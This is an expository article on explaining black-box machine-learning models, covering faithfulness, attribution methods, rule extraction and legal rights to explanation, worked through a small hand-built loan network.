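# Explaining Black-Box Models by Logic, Causes, Cases and Neuron Activations

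## The four forms of reasoning, and a small model to try them on

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to give people reasons for what a trained computer model does. Much of it concerns classifiers, which are models that take a description of something (a loan applicant, a photograph, a patient's test results) and return one of a few answers. A learning algorithm builds a classifier from past examples. Often the classifier predicts well, but nobody, including its builders, can explain in ordinary terms why it returned a particular answer.

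This matters most when the answer affects someone. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites a comparison of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores at least fifty points apart across three American credit-scoring companies. These consumers can hardly dispute a score without knowing what went into it. The survey also mentions a classifier for wolves and huskies that labelled an animal a wolf because there was snow in the background. Measuring its accuracy on similar photographs would not have exposed the fault.

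Someone explaining a model's decision can derive it from facts and rules, look for its causes, point to similar cases, or examine what the parts of the model computed while producing it. These four forms of reasoning rest on different evidence and fail in different ways.

### Terms

A black-box model is a trained model whose decisions people can observe but whose workings they either cannot see or cannot follow. People cannot see the workings of COMPAS, an American score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime, because its maker keeps them secret. The language model GPT-3 is hard to follow because it has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) regard going through them all as impractical. Publication may solve the problem of a secret formula, but publishing GPT-3's parameters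 would do little to help a reader understand the model.

The explainer is the person or program that gives an explanation, and the explainee is whoever receives it. In Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an explainer may account for its own decisions or for somebody else's. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, allow the explainee to be another machine. How much explanation is enough depends on what the explainee already knows. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, recall a 1983 BBC interview in which a reporter asked the physicist Richard Feynman why magnets repel. Feynman replied that a proper answer had to take the reporter's background into account, and that any answer could raise new questions.

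A global explanation covers the whole model, including every route to every possible outcome, while a local explanation covers one decision. Regulators often want a global explanation, and refused applicants often want a local one. A model can have a good local explanation even if nobody understands it globally.

Explanations also differ in when they are made. A post-hoc explanation is made after training, usually by feeding the model inputs and studying its answers, which Guidotti and colleagues call reverse engineering. This often produces a surrogate, a simpler model, such as a list of if-then rules, that imitates the black box. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the black box. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a surrogate with perfect fidelity reproduces all the black box's mistakes.

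A built-in explanation is part of the model's design. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a text classifier with two parts. The first picks words out of a review, and the second classifies the review from those words alone. The system outputs the chosen words with the answer, as its justification.

Researchers disagree about whether built-in explanations deserve more trust. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for models that are interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism that lets a language model give some words more weight than others. Researchers had treated attention weights as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on them. The warning seems right even for the two-part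 classifier, since its output shows which words it kept but not what the second part did with them.

Such a test measures whether an explanation is faithful, meaning true of how the model decides. An explanation is convincing (the literature says "plausible") when people find it believable, and it can be faithful or convincing without being both. For example, a developer might train a program on human-written explanations so that it produces similar text for each of a classifier's decisions. The text will sound like something a person would say, but nothing in that training ties it to how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They call this possibly the worst case.

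Asking users does not reveal the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because a sensible-looking highlight signals a correct answer. But the highlights would still misrepresent what the model used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore distinguishes between faithfulness, plausibility, and utility, which is whether the explanation helps its user reach a goal.

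High fidelity does not establish faithfulness either. It would if any two models that give the same answers had to reach them in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg list among the assumptions that tests of faithfulness have relied on. That assumption seems doubtful in general. One person can multiply 12 by 5 through repeated addition and another by halving 120, and their answers won't show which method each used. Jacovi and Goldberg also think a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never be found, since every explanation simplifies. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs.

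### Hidden units and attribution scores

A neural network consists of simple units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. Numbers that describe the case enter at the input layer. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs fit the examples. Hidden units are those between input and output, and a unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. A shallow network has one or two layers of hidden units.

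A very common choice for the fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

So 0.4 stays 0.4, and −1 becomes 0. AlRegib and Prabhushankar compare ReLU units to the yes/no splits of a decision tree, since each unit either passes a signal on or suppresses it. They point out that the comparison is limited, because a split tests a named property, such as age, while a hidden unit tests whatever mixture of inputs it learned in training.

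Many explanations never go near the hidden units and attach a number to each input instead. A feature-attribution score is the share of credit or blame that one input receives for one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the prediction as f(x) and compare it with the prediction f(x′) for some reference input x′. With scores φ₁ to φ_d for the d inputs, several of the best-known methods satisfy

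φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

If the model puts a patient's risk at 0.9 and the reference patient's at 0.2, the input scores have to add up to 0.7. The explanation then depends on how a method divides the 0.7 among the inputs. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the two most familiar methods. LIME switches the patient's inputs on and off, fits a simple linear formula to the model's answers, and uses its coefficients as the scores. SHAP estimates how much an input changes the output when it is added to each possible subset of the other inputs, and averages over the subsets.

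Both recipes require deciding what it means for an input to be absent. A patient always has some blood pressure, so the explainer has to replace it with another value, such as zero, the average, or a value typical of people who resemble the patient in other respects. Different choices give different scores. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that they put the inputs in the same order). They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a score means little until its author states them.

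### Four kinds of evidence

Take an invented hospital model that flags patients as high-risk, and suppose it has flagged a woman of 84 with low blood pressure.

An explanation by facts and rules treats the flag as the conclusion of an argument. It combines the patient's data with a rule that holds for the model, as in "The model flags everyone over 80 with low blood pressure, and she is 84 with low blood pressure." If the rule holds, the conclusion must follow, so the only doubt is about the rule. This form comes from the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that stored human expertise as hand-written rules. MYCIN, which helped doctors choose drugs for blood infections and meningitis, could list the rules that had led to a conclusion and, when it asked the doctor for a fact, show which rules needed it. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, expected both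 experts and laypeople to accept a program more readily if it could explain itself this way. Such a trace was almost automatically faithful, because the rules were the program. However, Čyras and colleagues note that it did not show the system's general goals or strategy, which a second generation of expert systems tried to supply. A neural network contains no list of rules to print, and extracting rules from one became a research topic of its own.

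A causal explanation identifies what made the difference to an outcome. The evidence comes from changing something and observing the result, or from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. An example is "Had her blood pressure been normal, the model would not have flagged her." Such experiments are easy to do on a trained model because anyone who can query it can change an input and run it again. Whether low blood pressure actually endangers her is a medical question that querying the model cannot answer.

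The causal form has its roots in the philosophy of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, the recent discussion begins with the deductive-nomological model, whose most influential statement is Carl Hempel's. On Hempel's account, to explain an event is to deduce it from true statements that include a law of nature. The account had problems because it relies more on facts and rules than on causes. For example, one can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Later philosophers made causation central to explanation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) covers their accounts from about 1990 on. In computer science, Judea Pearl's work supplied the graphs and the notation.

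An explanation by cases compares the decision with an earlier one. Its evidence is a store of past cases with known outcomes and a similarity metric, which is a formula for how close two cases are. A typical sentence would be "The stored patient most like her was 82, had nearly the same readings, and did badly." *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) classes this as reasoning by analogy and rates it a weak kind of generalisation because it relies on a single instance. Lawyers still reason this way when they argue from precedent. The form takes its name from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI whose programs solve new problems by going back to old ones. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) surveys systems that pair case-based reasoning with a neural network, using examples to explain the network's answers after the fact.

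An explanation by neuron activations describes what the hidden units did. Its evidence is the activations for this patient, the weights that carry them onward, and some account of what each unit responds to. An example is "Hidden unit 7 was strongly active; it responds to old age combined with low blood pressure, and it pushes the risk score up." The middle clause is the hardest to establish because it is someone's interpretation of the unit, whereas the activation is read directly from the computation. This is the only one of the four forms that requires access to the model's internals. It dates to the 1980s, when researchers examined the hidden units of small networks they had trained to see what the units had learned. Atakishiyev and colleagues would classify much of this work as debugging, which is useful to an engineer but of little help to an explainee who doesn't know what a layer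 is.

### Other ways of dividing the field

Surveys divide the subject differently. Guidotti and colleagues sort methods partly by "explanator", the kind of explanation a method produces, and list eight: decision trees, decision rules, feature importance, salient masks (highlighted parts of an image or text), sensitivity analysis, partial dependence plots (curves of the output against selected inputs), prototype selection and neuron activation. Trees and rules fit under facts and rules, prototypes fit under cases, and neuron activation is a form of its own. The remaining four all concern the influence of inputs, but Sarpong and Commey advise against calling them causal. They write that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors seldom state.

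Atakishiyev and colleagues sort whole explanatory systems by their components. Level 0 gives no explanation, level 1 gives one kind and level 2 offers alternatives. A level 3 system also takes account of what the explainee knows, and a level 4 system can hold a conversation with the explainee. In 2020 they knew of no system at the top two levels. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions now has the outward form of level 4, but its answers may not be faithful. Zhang and colleagues classify explanations by whether they attribute an output to the input features, the training data or the model's internal components. AlRegib and Prabhushankar classify them by the question the explainee asked.

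These schemes don't really conflict, since each uses a different criterion. The practical advantage of sorting by evidence is that a sceptic can see what to check.

The old division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction applies to all four forms. Wang and colleagues define deduction as reasoning from premises to a conclusion, induction as reasoning from instances to a generalisation, and abduction as reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation. An analyst uses induction to learn a rule from a thousand of the hospital model's answers, and deduction to apply that rule to one patient. Guessing what a hidden unit responds to, or what caused a surprising flag, is abduction, and the analyst should then deduce what else would have to be true if the guess were right and check whether it is. AlRegib and Prabhushankar hold that deduction plays little part in neural networks,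 because a network has to learn both its features and the logic that combines them. Their point is about how a network reaches its answers, and a person who has the weights on paper can still deduce each answer.

### The loan network

The following network, for an imaginary bank, is small enough for that. It has three yes/no inputs, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- x1: the applicant has a steady income
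- x2: the applicant has low debt
- x3: the applicant has a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the applicant does not

Two hidden units follow:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x3)

The bank approves the loan if h1 + h2 − 0.5 is above 0, and refuses it otherwise.

We name each applicant by three digits, one for each input. Applicant 101 has a steady income, does not have low debt, and has a guarantor. For this applicant, x1 + x2 − 1 = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so h1 is 0, while h2 is 1 and the output is 0.5. For applicant 000, the sum inside h1 is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The same arithmetic gives all eight rows.

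| Applicant | Steady income (x1) | Low debt (x2) | Guarantor (x3) | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 0.5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | approve |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | approve |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | approve |
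| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | approve |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | approve |

Covering the three columns between the inputs and the decision turns the network into a black box. The remaining columns show what an outsider could learn by sending in enough applications and recording the decisions. Because the table lists every possible applicant, anyone can check a claim about the network row by row. This is easy only because the network has few inputs. With thirty yes/no inputs, the table would have more than a billion rows.

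The weights are hand-picked, so there is no training data and no file of past customers. The table also doesn't show how many real applicants have a guarantor, or whether steady income and low debt tend to go together. Any explanation that depends on this information has to include it as an assumption.

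## Stating the question an explanation has to answer

Applicant 100 has a steady income but neither low debt nor a guarantor, and the loan network refuses the application. The question "why?" has several correct answers, and most of them would be useless to any particular person who asks it. Before running a method, the explainer should find out who is asking, what they are comparing the decision with, and whether they care about this one refusal or the whole model. The explainer's access to the model also matters, as does whether the asker needs a proof or would settle for a good indication.

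In *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) found that explanations had mostly depended on what AI systems could produce, not on what users needed. Their catalogue pairs nine types of explanation with questions a doctor might ask. A doctor who asks why the system recommends a new drug over her usual one wants the two compared. If she asks where else the system has made the same recommendation, she wants past cases. A trace of the program's steps, which is also in the catalogue, would answer neither question.

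### How people explain things to each other

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* surveys more than 250 social-science publications on explanation. He thought AI researchers had relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what will help a layperson. In the work he reviewed, everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

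Explanations are contrastive because people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, in which the fact is what happened and the foil is the alternative the asker has in mind. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well.

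People usually leave the foil unspoken when they ask a question, and other people infer it from language and tone, which is harder for software to do. However, Miller also reports that people tend to ask about events that surprise them, in which case the foil is whatever they expected. So the explainer can often find the foil by asking "What did you expect instead?"

Applicant 100 could have at least three foils in mind:

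- Why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me?
- Why did the bank refuse me when it approved my neighbour?
- Why did the bank refuse me this year when it approved me last year?

The neighbour question works well only if the two applicants are fairly alike. Lipton requires the fact and the foil to have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Applicants 100 and 110 differ in one input, but 100 and 011 differ in all three, so comparing the second pair gives the explainer little idea where to begin.

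Some foils are outputs the model can't give. Miller imagines a dialogue in which a program that classifies arthropods has labelled a picture as a spider, and the user asks why it didn't choose octopus. The program replies that it only classifies arthropods. Similarly, an applicant might ask why the bank refused her rather than offering a smaller loan. The loan network can only approve or refuse, so studying it won't answer her question, and she needs to ask whoever decided what the network should do.

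A foil also differs from a counterfactual, although writers often use the words interchangeably. The foil is another outcome, such as approval, while a counterfactual, in Miller's usage, supposes that a cause had been different, as in "if the applicant had had a guarantor".

The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber hold that some why-questions have no foil. People usually ask these questions out of curiosity about a plain fact, and the answer has to be an unbroken chain of causes. Miller leans towards the view that every why-question has a foil. The disagreement hardly matters for refused applicants, who nearly always have approval in mind as the foil, but an engineer studying the network may want the whole chain.

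People rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a possibly endless number, and cognitive biases influence the choice. A foil makes the selection easier. To explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, the explainer need only say that the animal has six legs and can leave out its eyes and wings.

Selection also gives the explainer room to mislead. Miller notes that the explainer and the recipient may have different goals, and that a system built to win trust might do better with a less likely explanation that convinces people. Someone therefore still has to check whether the chosen cause is faithful.

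Miller uses "social" to mean that an explanation transfers knowledge from one party to another, and that the explainer fits it to what they believe the other party already knows. This may take several turns. The user in his dialogue asks why the program chose spider over beetle, how it counted eight legs, and how it knows that spiders have eight, all before she gets to the octopus. The answers draw on the features of the animal, the workings of the program and the training data, so one conversation can need more than one form of reasoning.

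These findings rule out several kinds of answer to a layperson. One is a full list of causes. Miller calls extracting and displaying a causal chain "causal attribution", and says that it leaves the work of explaining to the user. Two complete accounts, one of the refusal and one of an approval, are not much better, because the asker still has to find the difference. A statistic alone also fails. If the bank says that most applicants like this one default, the applicant will want to know why they do, and Miller reports that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying without an underlying cause.

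Most of this evidence comes from people explaining things to other people. It is a reasonable guide to what a refused applicant will want from a bank, though only experiments with users can confirm that. It is a weaker guide to what an auditor needs.

### Access and strength of evidence

An explainer's findings depend on their access to the model. With only a record of past decisions, they can compare applicants but can't run experiments. If they can submit invented applications, they can change one input at a time and see the result. It helps if the model returns its score as well as its decision. Applicants 101 and 111 are both approved, but their scores of 0.5 and 1.5 show that one is much further from the approval threshold.

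An explainer with access to the training data can look up the examples the model learned from. One with access to the weights can calculate every activation and reason about inputs that nobody has tried. An explainer may have the weights without the data, as with the loan network, so these levels of access don't form a single order from least to most.

Access also limits what the explainer can prove. Suppose the question is whether the network ever refuses someone with a guarantor. Only four of the eight possible applicants have one, so four queries are enough to answer it. With thirty yes/no inputs, the same question would take more than 500 million queries.

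An analyst could instead test 1,000 such applicants, drawn at random. If the true share of refusals were 0.3%, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 tests would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if she finds none, she can be fairly confident that the share is below 0.3%. This is good evidence but not proof, and it applies only to the population she sampled from. Random combinations of inputs may look nothing like the bank's customers. With access to the model's weights, she might be able to prove the claim without trying every case.

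How much an explanation has to establish depends on its use. An applicant deciding whether to look for a guarantor needs to know what the model would decide in her own case if she had one, and a single query can show that as long as the model stays the same. A regulator who wants a guarantee about all applicants needs much more than one query.

### Four questions about the loan network

| Who asks | Question | What the explainer needs | Standard |
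|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant 100 | What could I change so that the bank would approve me? | Ability to query the network | Must hold for this applicant |
| Auditor | The bank's letter to 100 gives debt and the lack of a guarantor as its reasons. Do these guarantee a refusal, whatever the applicant's income? | Every relevant query, or the weights | Proof |
| Loan officer with application 110 | Which earlier case is most like this one, and how did it turn out? | A file of past cases and a similarity metric | Good indication |
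| Developer | Applicants 101 and 110 both score 0.5. Which hidden unit was responsible for each approval? | The weights and activations | A reading that survives experiments |

The word "could" in the applicant's question restricts the answer to things she can change. This rules out her age, which a real model might use. The auditor starts from one letter but asks about everyone to whom the same reasons apply. The loan officer can't get an answer until the bank has past cases. Only the developer can use an answer that mentions h1 or h2.

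### What the law asks for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The main ruling on what this means is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Its information also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and a list of other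 scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the result.

The Court of Justice held that she has a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

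A causal explanation fits that suggestion best and is close to what Miller's findings support. The suggestion is not a general rule, however, because the Court left the assessment to the Vienna court. Changing one input also doesn't show what other data the model used, so a careful lender would add a short description in terms of facts and rules. The words "actually applied" seem to require faithfulness, so a surrogate with high fidelity may not be enough.

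An explanation by cases could be difficult to share with an applicant because the similar case is another person. If a company believes the information contains other people's protected data or trade secrets, it has to give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The authority may therefore have enough access to ask the auditor's question even when the applicant does not.

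The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. People can ask whoever uses a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review.

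It is less clear when the right takes effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties for those systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows the general application date unchanged at 2 August 2026. Formally, then, Article 86 already applies, but it depends on a classification that does not yet apply, so it is unsettled whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

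Even after that date, the amended Act applies to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this would let a private bank keep using an older scoring model unaltered without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have its duties under the GDPR.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, the article may have little practical effect alongside the GDPR. It is probably most useful for decisions that a person makes with a system's help, which the GDPR right may not cover. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for official guidelines stating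 that an explanation must let people recognise a possible breach of the law and complain about it. When a person decides with a system's help, facts and rules could describe the main elements of the decision, and a causal explanation could show whether the system's output made a difference to it.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused credit applicants a right to specific reasons, usually through an adverse-action notice. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires creditors to give the principal reasons, and saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. Ranking the inputs by influence can supply these reasons, and the auditor's kind of proof can show whether they were sufficient for the refusal.

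The official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to choose the reasons for a refusal in more than one way, such as finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants. These different foils can produce different reasons for the same refusal. Under the commentary, the lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can therefore give "length of residence" as a reason and satisfy the rule without telling the applicant what she could change.

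## Describing a model with facts and rules

Doctors using MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, answered a series of questions before it recommended a drug, and could type WHY at any point. In a session that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the doctor types WHY when asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN replies that it is trying to determine the category of the organism, lists three facts it has already established, and prints the rule it is about to use. The rule is that if, in addition to those facts, the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again brings up the rule that needs the category. HOW works in the other direction, showing how MYCIN established a fact. When the doctor types HOW about the organism's gram stain,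 a laboratory test, the answer is "You said so", with the number of the question.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a record of each consultation. For every goal, it recorded which rules it had tried and why any of them had failed, so it could also explain why it had not reached a different conclusion.

These explanations were faithful, but they left out a good deal. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes trying to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and blackens permanent teeth. MYCIN couldn't give students this reason, since the rule contains only the age and the drug. MYCIN also often tested one hypothesis before another because somebody had entered that rule first. A trace can therefore be entirely faithful without showing that the rules are good.

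The loan network's trace consists of numbers rather than rules. For applicant 110, it is h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and a score of 0.5. An analyst who has the weights can sometimes read rules off the hidden units, but one who doesn't has to infer them from the network's outputs.

### Growing a tree from a network's answers

Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since the late 1980s, according to *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026). Many of the early methods needed a special kind of network or assumed that every hidden unit behaved like an on/off switch. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* dropped both requirements. Their algorithm, TREPAN, only sends inputs to the network and records the outputs.

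TREPAN begins by replacing the true outcomes in the training data with the network's own answers. It then grows a decision tree, which sorts inputs by asking one question after another. At each step it extends the branch where it has the most fidelity to gain:

priority = (share of inputs that reach the branch) × (1 − fidelity on those inputs)

A branch that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04. A branch that only 10% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.05 and goes first.

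Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of data as they go deeper, because each question splits the remaining examples into smaller groups. TREPAN makes up new examples that satisfy all the earlier conditions on the branch and has the network label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question. A question may have the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which keeps the tree smaller when a network adds up evidence. TREPAN ends a branch when it is very likely that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same answer. The authors also capped each tree at 15 questions to keep it readable.

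Every path through the finished tree is an if-then rule. The analyst then measures fidelity on new inputs, since a tree can fit the examples used to build it too closely. TREPAN's trees agreed with the network on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples across four data sets, and averaged between 9 and 12 questions. On heart-disease data, the network was right for 84.5% of patients and TREPAN's tree for 81.8%. A tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the true outcomes was right for 71.0%, so the network's answers were evidently more useful for training than the raw data.

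A surrogate that agrees with a model on a sample may still differ from it on other inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that agree with a model on a finite set of points from surrogates that must satisfy g(x) = h(x) for every input x in the domain, where h is the model and g the surrogate. The second condition is hard to check for most models, but for the loan network it means checking only eight rows.

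### Rules for the loan network

A decision tree limited to one split matches the network best when it splits on whether there is a guarantor. The resulting surrogate, "approve if and only if there is a guarantor", agrees with the network on seven of the eight applicants, a fidelity of 87.5%. Always answering "approve" would agree on five, so the surrogate improves on that baseline by two applicants.

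The surrogate fails on applicant 110, who has a steady income, low debt and no guarantor. A loan officer who relied on it would tell her to find a guarantor, which she doesn't need.

Single rules need two other measures. A rule's coverage is the share of inputs to which it applies, and its precision is the share of those inputs for which the model gives the answer the rule predicts.

| Rule | Applicants covered | Network approves | Coverage | Precision |
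|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, therefore approve | 001, 011, 101, 111 | 4 of 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Low debt, therefore approve | 010, 011, 110, 111 | 3 of 4 | 50% | 75% |
| Income and low debt, therefore approve | 110, 111 | 2 of 2 | 25% | 100% |

The low-debt rule is wrong for 010, who has neither an income nor a guarantor. Adding the income condition removes the error but halves the coverage, the usual trade-off when making a rule more accurate.

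Two of these rules reproduce the whole network if they form a list, in which the first rule that applies decides:

1. If there is a guarantor, approve.
2. Otherwise, if there is a steady income and low debt, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

This list has 100% fidelity on every possible applicant, but the network computes h1 and h2 in parallel rather than working through a list.

### Rules and formulas for one decision

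An applicant may want only a rule that covers her own case. In 2018, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published Anchors, a method for finding such a rule. It searches for a few facts about the case that are usually enough to produce the model's decision. To test a candidate rule, it keeps those facts fixed, draws random values for the others and measures how often the model's answer stays the same, which is the rule's precision. Among the rules that reach a chosen precision, such as 95%, it picks the one that covers the largest share of cases.

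For applicant 110, with the free inputs drawn by coin toss, "low debt" has a precision of 75%, and so does "steady income". Together they reach 100%, so the pair is the anchor. Applicant 111 has the same two facts, but for her "guarantor" alone reaches 100% and covers twice as many applicants as the pair, so it is her anchor instead. In a model with many inputs, precision is estimated from random samples, so an estimate of 100% does not prove that the rule always holds.

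LIME, which the same three researchers had published in 2016, produces a formula instead of a rule. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) gives its objective as

ξ(x) = argmin over g of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, x is the input to explain, and g is a candidate simple model, usually a linear formula. L measures how much g's outputs differ from f's near x, πₓ weights each input by its closeness to x, and Ω penalizes complexity in g. The chosen model is the g with the smallest sum of L and Ω.

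Much depends on πₓ. Suppose an analyst explains the approval of 110, coding approve as 1 and refuse as 0 and leaving out the penalty. If she counts only this applicant and the three who differ from her in one input (010, 100 and 111), the linear formula that fits best is

x1 + x2 − 1

It is exactly right for these four applicants, and the guarantor has no weight in it at all. If she counts all eight applicants equally, the best fit is

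0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.75·x3

Now the guarantor has three times the weight of each of the other two inputs. Both formulas are correct least-squares fits to the same network. LIME normally reduces each sample's weight gradually with distance instead of using a cutoff, but someone still has to choose how fast the weight falls.

A linear formula also imitates a model less accurately as the model becomes more complex. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured how closely three kinds of local surrogate matched a network as layers were added, using five data sets. LIME's usual linear surrogate lost fidelity fastest. An ordinary decision tree also lost fidelity, and the paper's proposed method, a tree with gradual splits, lost the least.

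### How extracted rules mislead

The guarantor rule's 87.5% fidelity counts all eight kinds of applicant equally, but a bank's applicants are not evenly spread across them. Suppose that 80% of applicants have a steady income, 70% have low debt and 10% have a guarantor, independently of one another. Then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%, are of type 110 (steady income, low debt, no guarantor). The rule gets this type wrong, so its fidelity drops to about 50%. The rival surrogate "approve if and only if there is a steady income and low debt" agrees with the network on only five of the eight rows, but its fidelity among these applicants is 95.6%. It errs only for the few who have a guarantor but lack a steady income, low debt or both.

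A fidelity figure means little unless its author also states where the test inputs came from. TREPAN makes up inputs by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, which ignores how features occur together. Real customer records preserve those combinations, but they may contain too few examples of a rare group to reveal errors there. If a group makes up 2% of customers, a surrogate can be wrong about every member of it and still have a fidelity of 98%. Reporting fidelity separately for each group and each decision would expose such errors. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. For the guarantor rule, the only such region would be row 110.

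Several surrogates can also have the same fidelity. As conditions for approval, "guarantor", "low debt or guarantor" and "income or guarantor" each agree with the network on seven of the eight rows, and err on 110, 010 and 100 respectively. Fidelity alone gives an explainer no reason to prefer one of them, but the choice determines which applicant gets a false explanation. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), whoever provides local explanations has so many options that they can pick one that suits them without being detected. With the two LIME formulas, for example, a lender that wanted to play down the guarantor would choose the small neighbourhood.

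Even a surrogate with good fidelity may use different inputs from the model. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of turning a random forest, a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, into something readable. It used 11 simulated settings and 67 benchmark data sets, and measured how closely each surrogate matched the forest's predictions and its use of variables. No method was best at everything. In two of the simulations, the method that matched the forest's use of variables most closely was the worst at matching its predictions. An audit of whether a model uses age or sex therefore can't rely on a surrogate just because its predictions match the model's.

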